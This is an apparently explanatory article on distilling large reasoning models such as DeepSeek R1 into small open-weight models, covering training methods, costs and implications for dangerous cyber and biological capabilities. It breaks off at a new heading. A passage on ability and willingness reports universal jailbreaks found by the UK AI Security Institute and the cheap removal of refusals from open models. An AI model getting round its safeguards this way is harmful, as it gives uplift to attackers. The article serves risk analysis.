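# Distilling the reasoning of frontier AI models into small open models, and what it means for dangerous capabilities

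## Small models, large models and the question of which are dangerous

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Developers use it to make small, cheap models that keep part of the skill of large, expensive ones. It became a policy matter in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a large model, R1, and six smaller models trained on R1's written reasoning, all free to download. Many efforts to keep AI from helping with cyber attacks or weapons focus on the newest and largest models, which only a few companies can afford to build. That focus may be too narrow if a model small enough to run on a home computer can do much of what those models can.

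### What a model is, and who holds it

A language model is a program that continues a text one word or piece of a word at a time. Its output depends on its parameters, or weights, which are usually billions of numbers that set how strongly each part of the model's network acts on the next. Training finds good values for these numbers. In pre-training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly whenever the model predicts the next word badly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

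Developers then adjust the model in post-training. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on examples of the output they want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and an algorithm adjusts it based on the scores its results receive.

Running a trained model, called inference, does not change its parameters and costs far less than training it. Anyone who obtains the parameters therefore gets the result of the training without paying for it.

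A model's size determines who can run it. R1 has 671 billion parameters and takes up 688.6 gigabytes on disk, according to *DeepSeek R1*, an unsigned online profile, so it needs server equipment. "Small" has no official meaning, but about 40 billion parameters is a practical upper limit, because one consumer graphics card can just about run a model of that size. At half a byte per parameter, a common degree of compression, the model fills 20 gigabytes of memory. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given date. Frontier models have usually been large too, so "frontier" and "large" are easily confused.

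A developer can keep a model's parameters private or publish them. The developer of a closed model runs it on its own servers, and users send requests through a chat window or an API (an interface that lets other software use the model). With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, run them and modify them. Some companies offer a middle option, letting customers fine-tune a closed model without giving them its parameters. People often call open-weight models "open source", but that label properly requires the training code and data as well, which few developers release.

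Open weights let a clinic adapt a model to its medical notes without sending the data to anyone, and they let researchers study the model's internal workings. But once the weights are released, nobody can recall the copies.

### Reasoning models, and a riddle

A reasoning model is a language model whose developer has trained it to write out a long reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until somebody grinds it, and sits dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and defended this by saying that a sugar cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. The reasoning model went through the riddle line by line in its trace, compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues, and settled on the coffee bean.

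This extra text takes more computation every time somebody uses the model, but reasoning models do much better in mathematics, programming and science, where an early mistake ruins everything after it. The traces can include corrections. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, prints a trace from a forerunner of R1 that works on an equation for several lines of algebra, breaks off with "Wait, wait", and starts again from the beginning.

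Suppose a developer wants a small model to handle such riddles. The developer gives the riddle to the large reasoning model and saves everything it writes, including the rejected pencil. In the resulting training example, the riddle is the input, and the trace and answer are the output to reproduce. Training goes through that output word by word. Where the small model would have continued differently, the algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the large model's next word more likely. One riddle teaches the small model little that applies to other riddles. But over a great many problems, certain patterns recur, such as taking the clues one at a time, listing candidates and checking each against the clues. The small model can then apply these patterns to a riddle that was not in the training set.

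In its simplest form, distillation is supervised fine-tuning of one model, the student, on examples written by another, the teacher. The student's developer needs the teacher's text but not its parameters. For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report* describes distillation as a way for advanced capabilities to spread even from closed models. The report also notes that distillation cannot directly push the best models further, because it needs a teacher that already exists.

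### What counts as dangerous

The capabilities at issue are serious help with cyber attacks and with biological or chemical weapons. People already have search engines and textbooks, so whether a model's help is serious has to be judged against a baseline. The usual measure is uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than without it.

The *International AI Safety Report* describes a cyber attack as a chain that runs from scouting a target, through finding and exploiting a weakness in its software, to stealing data or destroying systems. A model that finds an unknown flaw in a widely used program and writes the code to exploit it adds a great deal to that chain, while one that only explains what ransomware is adds nothing. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a scale for capabilities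 between these two. AISI grades its test tasks by the experience a human would need, from a technical non-expert up to a specialist with ten or more years in the field. In 2025 it tested the first model to complete any task of the top grade.

For biology and chemistry, the worry is mostly about expertise. Someone who wants to make a weapon has to follow long laboratory procedures and work out what went wrong when they fail, which normally takes years of practical experience. AISI tested one part of this, writing a protocol for a virology procedure. Non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Making a weapon also requires equipment, regulated materials and manual skill, and experts disagree about how much these barriers hold back a novice.

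The companies' decisions reflect this doubt. OpenAI rates a model as "High" if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". In 2025 it applied the safeguards for that rating to ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking as a precaution, without definitive evidence that they met this standard. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections the same year because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for them. When a model is called "dangerous" in this field, it often means that its developer could no longer show that it was safe.

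### Ability and willingness

A model's ability to help with an attack is distinct from its willingness to do so when asked. "Willingness" here means how likely the whole system is to provide an answer that the model can produce, and implies nothing about motives.

Developers reduce a model's willingness to help with dangerous requests by training it to refuse them, filtering its inputs and outputs, and banning users they suspect of misuse. None of these measures removes the underlying knowledge. AISI has found universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across a range of forbidden requests, in every system it has tested, and the resulting answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The effort required varies. For biological misuse, one system took an expert 10 minutes to jailbreak, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours.

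AISI found almost no relation between how capable models are, measured by their scores on a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA, and how well they resist attack. Differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097). Resistance seems to depend mainly on how much work the developer has put into the defences.

Users of an open-weight model can decide whether it refuses harmful requests. Basic techniques remove trained refusals cheaply, as AISI notes, and anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can leave out the filters. When the institute tested V4-Pro, a later DeepSeek model, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), occasional refusals barely slowed the work. A test that counts how often an open model declines harmful requests therefore describes the model as released, before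 users modify it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that a worst-case assessment of an open model has to examine the model after hostile modification, and adds that few evaluators do this.

A somewhat weaker model with no safeguards may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one with good safeguards. "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk," as Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit, put it in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

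It is also easy to overestimate the danger of a small model. One that answers every question about nerve agents looks alarming, but its answers may be wrong, and a novice would be unable to tell. How often a model complies is easy to measure but shows little about how capable it is.

Ability is not entirely fixed either, because it depends partly on scaffolding, the tools and instructions that engineers build around a model. AISI improved one leading model's scaffolding and raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points without changing the model itself. Test scores are therefore better read as a minimum estimate of ability than as a maximum. Developers can also limit ability directly by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, which is a different kind of protection from a refusal.

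### One idea in three strengths

The belief that danger sits with the newest and largest models can mean at least three things:

- (a) The newest large model reaches a hazardous capability first.
- (b) Only that model has the capability.
- (c) Restricting that model is therefore enough.

Test results support the claim that closed models from leading companies reach dangerous capabilities first. AISI has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023, and the most capable models on its evaluations have consistently been closed ones from these companies. Two of the largest jumps it has seen came in April 2026, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both closed. A plausible explanation is that advances over the past decade have come largely from bigger training runs, which few organisations can afford. Distillation gives no reason to expect a different pattern, since a student model can only learn from a teacher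 that already exists.

The claim that only the newest large model has the capability appeals to common sense. If an ability took hundreds of millions of dollars and a warehouse of chips to produce, it would be odd to find it on a gaming computer. The safeguard decisions of 2025 also fit the claim, because each concerned a model at the top of its company's range. The claim may well be true on the day such a model launches, but the consequences for policy depend on how long it stays true, and would be very different for a few weeks than for five years.

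Restricting large models is attractive because it is practical. There are few of them, and the companies that run them are well known. A company with a closed model can watch for misuse, ban accounts, repair weak safeguards and, if necessary, withdraw the model. Lawmakers can single out large models with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Students, start-ups and most researchers would fall below it, so the policy, if it works, would burden few people.

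AISI makes a more modest case for restriction. It expects the cost of building a model of any given capability to keep falling, which will make it steadily harder to ensure that every capable model has safeguards. Strong defences on the leading models still create an "adaptation buffer" between when defenders learn of a capability and when attackers can readily use it. In that time, software makers can repair flaws and governments can prepare. This argument can hold even if restriction only delays attackers' access and cannot prevent it.

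Some of the three claims could be true and others false. The largest model could always be the first to gain a capability, and others could still match it within months. Even if only one company had a capability, securing the model's parameters would not keep it from spreading if the answers the company sells were enough to train another model to do the same.

### January 2025

DeepSeek's release put this last possibility into practice outside research. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek (2025) announced R1, claimed that it performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, and published the six distilled models alongside it. They ranged from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, so the biggest is somewhat too large for a consumer graphics card. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that DeepSeek made them by taking models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, both open model families, and training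 them further on R1's output. The licence allowed anyone else to train models on R1's output too. In its paper, DeepSeek said it made the small versions to widen access while using less energy, and because they would be useful to researchers.

DeepSeek released the small versions on the same day as the large model, R1. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B*, a profile by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ranks the 14-billion-parameter version fifth among the 105 models it tracked at the time of release. This version scores 135 on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. DeepSeek's own general-purpose model of 26 December 2024, which supplied the base for R1, scores 132. That model came out less than four weeks earlier and has 671 billion parameters, about 48 times as many.

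Two facts limit what we can conclude about dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek distilled its own model and invited others to copy it, so the episode did not test whether a company can prevent copying when it wants to. The index measures general capability, and mathematics is among the small model's strongest subjects, so a high ranking does not show whether the 14-billion-parameter model could guide a novice through a laboratory procedure or an intruder through a secured network.

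## How a large model's reasoning is copied into a small one

In the riddle example, the student trains on whatever the teacher writes. DeepSeek added a filter that discards wrong solutions, which requires problems with known answers. Filtering works best for mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers.

### From a problem to a training example

*DeepSeek-R1* includes a training example based on a competition problem about a sum of square roots. The task is to find the only whole number n for which the sum's smallest possible value is also a whole number. The teacher's trace first treats each root as the longest side of a right-angled triangle, then uses calculus to reduce the sum's minimum to √(n⁴ + 289). After a remark that this result is suspiciously simple, the trace goes back over the earlier steps. It then tries to find values of n that make n⁴ + 289 a perfect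 square, arrives at n = 12, and confirms it by substitution (20,736 + 289 = 145²), followed by a short, tidy solution.

DeepSeek sampled several attempts at each problem from the teacher and kept only the correct ones. It checked mathematics attempts by comparing the final answer with the known one, and programming attempts by running the code against test cases. Two programming-contest sites keep their tests private, so DeepSeek built its own for 7,655 of their problems. An older model wrote candidate tests, and DeepSeek dropped any that a correct program failed, then selected those that caught faulty programs. When no simple rule could check an answer, another model compared it with a reference answer. DeepSeek also removed attempts that were hard to read, such as those that mixed languages.

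Checking only the final answer can let flawed reasoning into the training set, because a trace can contain a bad step and still end in the right answer.

The finished set held 804,745 examples. Their length is usually given in tokens, meaning words or pieces of words.

| Field | Examples | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 |
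| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General (writing, translation, factual questions) | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| All | 804,745 | 5,355 |

Mathematics and code make up three quarters of the examples and 92% of the text, so these student models were trained on very little reasoning about anything else.

### Learning one token at a time

Suppose the student has the problem and the first half of the trace in front of it, and the teacher's next token is "Wait". The student assigns a probability to every token it could write next. The loss at this position, the number that training tries to reduce, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the student gave to "Wait". If that probability was 50%, the loss is 0.69. If it was 1%, the loss is 4.6, and if the student was certain of "Wait", the loss is zero. Over a whole example, the loss is the average:

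loss = −(1/T) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)]

Here x is the problem, y₁ to y_T are the teacher's tokens, and p is the student's probability for each token given everything before it. At each position, training raises the student's raw score for the teacher's token in proportion to 1 − p. Tokens the student would have written anyway therefore change almost nothing. Most tokens in a line of routine algebra are like this. The student learns mostly where the teacher does something the student would not have done, such as stopping to check.

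The loss measures how closely the student follows the text, not whether the mathematics is right, so only the filter can keep errors out.

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, 2015) described an older form of distillation that uses more information per token. The student learned to match all of the teacher's probabilities, including those for answers that the teacher did not choose. In the example above, when the trace reaches n² = 144, the teacher might give 90% to "12", 9% to "−12" and almost nothing to "7". The text shows only the 12, but the probabilities also show that −12 is far more plausible than 7.

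Copying a teacher model's text loses less than one might expect. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab points out in its October 2025 post *On-Policy Distillation* that text sampled from the teacher is an unbiased estimate of the teacher's probabilities. Given enough examples, training on the text aims at the same target as training on the probabilities directly, but with more noise.

Text is also far more practical. Qwen3, Alibaba's 2025 model family, has a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Storing a probability for each of them at every position of a 5,000-token trace would take about 758 million numbers, while the text alone takes 5,000 tokens. Any model can also train on any text, but full matching in its basic form requires the teacher and student to have the same vocabulary, which models from different companies rarely do.

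### How good the students are

DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models on this data, going through the full set two to three times. It expected that adding reinforcement learning would raise the scores substantially, but left it out to show what copying could do alone.

The table shows the percentage of problems each model solves in a single attempt. AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition, MATH-500 is a set of 500 easier competition problems, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming contest tasks. GPQA Diamond is a subset of the GPQA science questions.

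| Model | Starting point | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 16.9 | 33.8 |
| Distilled 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 37.6 | 49.1 |
| Distilled 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 39.6 | 49.0 |
| Distilled 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 53.1 | 59.1 |
| Distilled 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 57.2 | 62.1 |
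| Distilled 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 57.5 | 65.2 |
| 32B, reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B | 47.0 | 91.6 | 40.2 | 55.0 |
| R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 97.3 | 65.9 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | – | 9.3 | 74.6 | 32.9 | 49.9 |

On AIME, the 32-billion-parameter student scores within about seven points of R1, which has about 20 times as many parameters. The gap between the student and its actual teacher may be smaller. DeepSeek describes the reasoning traces as coming from a version of R1 partway through its training, and the version that fits this description scored 74.0%, 1.4 points above the student. A student can get this close partly because the filter removed the teacher's failures, so the student learned from a better-than-average sample of the teacher's work.

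The 70-billion-parameter student does no better on AIME than the 32-billion-parameter one, perhaps because it started from Llama rather than Qwen. Single-attempt scores also understate the smaller students' ability. When DeepSeek let each model try every AIME problem 64 times and took its most frequent answer, the 7B and 32B students both scored 83.3%. The 7B student can evidently reach many of the right answers, but not reliably in a single attempt.

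These scores may be somewhat inflated, because the models may have seen test questions during training. DeepSeek took its mathematics training problems from competitions held before 2023 and removed passages that overlapped with test questions, but it admits that this cannot catch paraphrased questions. It also had no control over the data Alibaba and Meta had used to train the models it started from, and AIME 2024 problems were online well before some of those models came out.

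### Why copying beat trial and error

The row for reinforcement learning comes from a direct comparison. DeepSeek took the same 32B base model and, instead of training it on traces, had it attempt mathematics, coding and science problems for more than 10,000 training steps. Each step had 512 attempts, for a total of over five million. This model scored 47.0% on AIME, while the student trained with two or three passes over roughly 800,000 examples scored 72.6%.

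Much of the difference arises because DeepSeek's reinforcement learning favours models that are already fairly good. For each problem, the model writes 16 attempts, and a program scores each one. The algorithm then makes an attempt more likely if it scored above the group's average and less likely if it scored below. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from them (leaving aside a separate reward for correct layout). A model with a 1% chance of solving a hard problem on each attempt will fail all 16 about 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶), so most of the work on that problem is wasted. A stronger model with a 20% chance on each attempt will fail all 16 only about 3% of the time.

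Even a successful attempt provides little training signal in reinforcement learning. A right answer at the end of a 5,000-token attempt does not show which tokens mattered, whereas a teacher's trace gives the student a target at every token. According to Thinking Machines, reinforcement learning supplies a fixed number of bits per attempt, however long the attempt is, while the information from a teacher grows with the number of tokens.

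The student also only has to learn the reasoning methods that worked for the teacher. R1 developed these methods through long trial and error, starting from a much larger base model, and the small model had little chance of finding them by itself.

Small models can benefit from reinforcement learning, but results vary. DeepSeek reported that early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful gains on AIME, because the models began repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. In another of its experiments, a 7B model already specialised in mathematics reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-following version of that model. Reinforcement learning seems to work better after a small model has learned by copying a larger one, as the results for Qwen3 show.

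### Letting the student write and the teacher grade

A student that trains only on its teacher's text gets no practice in dealing with its own mistakes. If it has a 0.1% chance at each token of writing something the teacher would never write, its chance of avoiding this over 5,000 tokens is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, which is less than 1%. After the first slip, the student is continuing text unlike anything in its training data, which makes another slip more likely. Many slips are harmless, and R1's traces do contain corrections, but only of the kinds of mistakes a strong model makes, and a small model makes other kinds.

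On-policy distillation deals with this by swapping the roles. The student writes the solution and the teacher grades it. The teacher does not have to write anything. It reads the student's text once and computes, for each token, how likely it would have been to write the same thing at that point. The score for a token is

score = log p(teacher) − log p(student)

If the student gave a token a 60% chance and the teacher would have given it 90%, the score is +0.4, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher would have given it 1%, the score is −4.1, and training makes it less likely. Because the student wrote the text, the corrections apply to situations the student actually gets into. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason the method reduces the build-up of errors.

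Thinking Machines compares three ways of training a small model to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and being told only who won. Copying a teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of the beginner's own moves.

To illustrate this grading, the company gave a 4-billion-parameter student a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, where the answer is zero because they melt. The student treated it as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave its worst grades to the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning. It barely penalized the wrong final answer, because that answer followed naturally from the text before it. An ordinary right-or-wrong check would have graded only the final answer.

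There is a further difference, which matters most for a small model. Training on the teacher's text punishes the student whenever it gives a low probability to something the teacher wrote. A student that lacks the capacity to imitate every method the teacher uses ends up spreading itself thinly over all of them. According to *Decomposed On-Policy Distillation for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026), this can produce implausible chains of reasoning that jump from one method to another. Grading the student's own text punishes it only for writing what the teacher would not. It can settle on one method that the teacher also uses and leave the rest alone. (In the literature, the two objectives are the forward and the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence.)

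Alibaba used both methods for its small Qwen3 models, first copying and then grading. The Qwen team also compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning on its 8B model, in results that Thinking Machines reproduces. After copying alone, the model scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. From that point, reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 graphics processor (GPU) hours, and on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

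Thinking Machines then ran its own version. It first trained an 8B base model on 400,000 problems with traces, after which the model scored 60% on the same test. On-policy distillation on about 77,000 more problems raised the score to 70%. The company estimates that reaching 70% by copying alone would have taken about 2 million problems and 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on whether the computation used to write the traces is counted. That estimate extrapolates well beyond the data. The company also used its own commercial training service for the work and has an interest in a good result. Still, its findings agree with Alibaba's.

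The method has since become common. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an overview by Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models, describes how several leading open models were trained partly this way. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, for instance, learned from more than ten teachers, each specializing in one area. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the general form of this approach, in which a routing rule sends each problem to the teacher for that field.

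Some experiments need little computation. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) trained students of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters for only 100 steps each, and one server with eight GPUs was enough for the smallest. The teachers were also small, with between 4 and 31 billion parameters. Researchers also reduce the computation needed for grading. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) compares teacher and student on only the 16 most likely tokens under the student model at each point, and *Muted Distillation* (2026) uses only the token that the student wrote.

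On-policy distillation does not always work. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies two conditions for success. The teacher and student must reason in compatible ways, and the teacher must offer abilities the student has not already encountered in training. A higher test score alone does not make a model a useful teacher. In practice, the student's developer also needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote. Anyone can compute these with an open-weight teacher, but a chat window does not provide them.

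### How few examples are enough

DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, but two projects from early 2025 suggested that far fewer might be enough. *s1* (Muennighoff and colleagues) and *LIMO* (Ye and colleagues) each fine-tuned a 32B Qwen model on about 1,000 or fewer carefully chosen examples and reported large gains in competition mathematics. The *s1* result does not come from the examples alone, because the method also forces the model to reason for longer when it runs, which takes extra computation on every problem (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026).

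A thousand examples cannot contain much mathematics, so the base model probably learned the mathematics in pre-training, and the examples mainly show it how to work at length and check itself. If so, other ways of getting the model to do this should also work, even without any reasoning traces.

Large models, at least, can learn to reason without being trained on a teacher model's reasoning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, from its base model by reinforcement learning alone. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the only feedback it received was whether its answers were correct and properly laid out. However, the pre-training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, which weakens this evidence because the base model may already have seen a good deal of AI-written reasoning. DeepSeek's experiment on a 7B mathematics model avoids that problem.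 That model came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, and it still improved through reinforcement learning. It also reached 18.1% on the 2025 AIME papers, which were written after its pre-training ended. The improvement still left it far below the 55.5% that DeepSeek's distilled 7B model scored on the 2024 test.

Thinking Machines provides the most striking support for this explanation. The company improved an 8B base model by reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 training steps, whereas reinforcement learning had taken 70. The company then repeated the experiment with a single problem, a limit from a calculus course. The student wrote 5,120 solutions, the teacher graded them token by token, and the student came close to the teacher's AIME score. A model cannot learn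 competition mathematics from one calculus problem. But the teacher was only a modestly adjusted version of the student, so the experiment was bound to favour this explanation. It does not show that one problem would be enough to pass on skills from a much larger model.

Other results suggest that quantity matters a great deal. Thinking Machines trained its 8B model on traces from OpenThoughts, a project that publishes large sets of reasoning examples. After the first 50,000 to 100,000 problems, the model's AIME score rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of problems, so each equal gain required several times as many examples as the last. If the examples only brought out an ability the model already had, the score should have leveled off early, but it was still rising at 400,000 problems.

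Small students in particular seem to need more training examples. In *Training Small Reasoning LLMs with Cognitive Preference Alignment*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a general-purpose 7B Qwen model on 17,000 traces, many times the amount in *s1* or *LIMO*. Its score on AIME 2024, a test of 30 problems, rose only from 10% to 20%, or three more correct answers. DeepSeek's 7B student scored 55.5% after training on 800,000 examples, though it started from a model specialised in mathematics.

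Part of the trouble may be that the traces suit a larger model. Cai and colleagues give the example of a geometry problem that a large model solves with vector algebra, while a small one does better by cutting the figure into simple shapes. They had a large model judge whether each trace was too terse or too complicated for the student, rewrite it if necessary, and check the new version. Training on these traces raised the score to 26.7%, and further training on pairs of better and worse traces raised it to 30%. Those gains are only two more problems solved and then one more, so they could be luck. On MATH-500, which has far more problems, the score rose from 80.0% with the original traces to 84.4% after both stages of training.

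The evidence supports a limited version of the explanation. A few examples can bring out long, self-checking reasoning if the base model already knows the subject. A model, especially a small one, needs many more examples to reason this way reliably. Reasoning this way also doesn't supply facts that the base model never learned, which becomes important outside mathematics.

### What the copying costs

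A standard rule of thumb gives the amount of computation needed to train a model:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on ordinary decimal numbers. Reading a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Training the 32B student would take about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP (6 × 32 billion parameters × 10 billion tokens) if the examples average 5,000 tokens and training goes through all 800,000 of them two and a half times. DeepSeek's own figures are close to both assumptions. Its examples averaged 5,355 tokens and training made two to three passes, which gives a range of 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

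Pre-training the same model took far more computation. Alibaba's Qwen team says it trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as Qwen2.5, which implies 18 trillion for the Qwen2.5 32B base model. By the same rule, that is about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so distillation added less than 0.1% to the computation already used to train the student.

This training would cost less than $3,000 at the rental price of $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumes in its accounts. The estimate assumes that one of the H800 chips DeepSeek used sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible working speed, so the training takes roughly 1,400 chip-hours. A real project would cost more, because developers rarely get everything right in a single run.

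The figure depends on the number of tokens used per problem. The computation that Thinking Machines reports for its 8B model implies nearly 20,000, either because the traces were longer or because training repeated them. At that rate, the 32B run would need about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is four times the earlier figure but still only about 0.2% of the computation used for pre-training.

None of these figures includes the teacher. In Thinking Machines' accounts, writing the traces took more than twice as much computation as training the student on them. DeepSeek says that creating its fine-tuning data took 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000, and that the whole process of turning its base model into R1, including R1-Zero and that data, took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000. Pre-training the base model was extra. Someone who downloads a finished set of traces and an open base model doesn't have to pay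 for any of this.

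## What the small model does not acquire

The smallest model DeepSeek distilled from R1 has 1.5 billion parameters and scores 83.9% on MATH-500, which is 86% of R1's score of 97.3%. On GPQA Diamond, it scores 33.8% and R1 scores 71.5%. Each GPQA question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%. The small model beats guessing by 8.8 points, only about 19% of R1's 46.5-point margin.

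### Measuring what carries over

The table repeats this calculation for five students, using the scores in *DeepSeek-R1*. The two mathematics tests are not multiple choice, so those columns need no correction for guessing.

| Student | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond, above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 86% | 36% | 19% |
| 7B | 95% | 70% | 52% |
| 14B | 97% | 87% | 73% |
| 32B | 97% | 91% | 80% |
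| 70B | 97% | 88% | 86% |

The contrast between 86% and 19% is partly due to difficulty, as the AIME column shows. MATH-500 is easy enough that even a weak student does well, but on harder mathematics the 1.5B student keeps only about a third of R1's score. Science still trails mathematics at every size up to 32B, and at 70B it is almost level with hard mathematics.

These shares don't show what distillation contributed, because the student could already do something before training. A fairer measure is the gap recovered:

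gap recovered = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

If the 1.5B student's base model had scored 70% on MATH-500 (an invented figure), the student would have recovered 13.9 of 27.3 points, or 51%, which is much less than 86%. The formula also corrects for guessing, because the base model's score includes lucky guesses too.

The baseline has to be the same model before distillation, on the same test and with the same number of attempts. It also has to be a version that can follow the test's instructions. A raw base model may fail only because it gives its answers in the wrong format, in which case distillation raises its score by teaching it the format. DeepSeek did not publish baseline scores for its students alongside their results, so readers cannot use its table to calculate how much of the gap distillation recovered.

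Distillation took small models far past the general-purpose models of the time in competition mathematics but only brought them roughly level in science, though the comparison is indirect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model that Anthropic released in 2024, scored 16.0% on AIME and 65.0% on GPQA Diamond. The 32B student scored 57 points higher on AIME and 3 points lower on GPQA. The 7B student scored six times as high as GPT-4o on AIME and about the same on GPQA.

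One explanation is that only about 10,000 of DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples were about science. Another is that science questions depend more on facts, and that facts transfer less easily than ways of working.

### Methods and facts

A habit such as checking a result by substitution appears in thousands of traces and carries over to new problems. But the student can learn the boiling point of a particular compound only if a trace happens to include it, and that fact helps only with questions about that compound.

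Facts also take up space. A university's founding year, if it lies between 1500 and 2025, takes about 9 bits to store, and a model can't work it out from anything else. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses this example and cites estimates that a model stores 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a 1.5B model has room for less than a gigabyte of facts, no matter how good its teacher is.

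Li, who works at Pine AI, tested the idea with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, many of them about founding years or little-known computer scientists. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count (R² = 0.91). Each tenfold increase in size added about 15 points.

Comparing older and newer models of the same size is more informative. Scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 points a month. Scores on Li's questions rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and scores on SimpleQA, another test of short factual questions, rose by 0.03. Over nearly three years, better training made small models much better at science exams but hardly improved their recall of obscure facts.

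The study is a single-author preprint, and the SimpleQA comparison covers only ten models. The study also complicates the explanation for the GPQA scores. If models of a fixed size can gain 2 points a month on GPQA, the test can't depend mainly on stored facts. Some of what the 1.5B student lacked in January 2025 was probably skill that better training could have supplied.

A model can also store a fact and fail to produce it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested storage by giving the model the passage leading up to a fact and having it supply the rest. They tested recall by asking about the fact without the passage, in different wordings and in both directions ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?").

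In Google's Gemma 3 family, the 1-billion-parameter model neither stored nor could infer 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter model. The strongest closed models stored 95 to 98% of the facts. When reasoning models failed to recall a stored fact directly, they recovered it 40 to 65% of the time if allowed to reason first. For facts they had not stored, they answered correctly after reasoning at most 20% of the time, and some of those answers may be good guesses.

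Reasoning therefore helps somewhat with facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) attributes most of the benefit to the model writing down related facts, which makes the right one easier to retrieve. Simple questions benefited as much as those that needed several steps. The effect also appears in R1, which scores 30.1% on SimpleQA, compared with 24.9% for DeepSeek's ordinary model built on the same base. That gain is modest next to the one on AIME, where the score rises from 39.2% to 79.8%.

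A small student model gains less from distilled reasoning because it has less stored knowledge to retrieve. It may also state wrong facts convincingly. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports that distillation without reinforcement learning introduced subtler fabrications on factual questions.

### Looking things up

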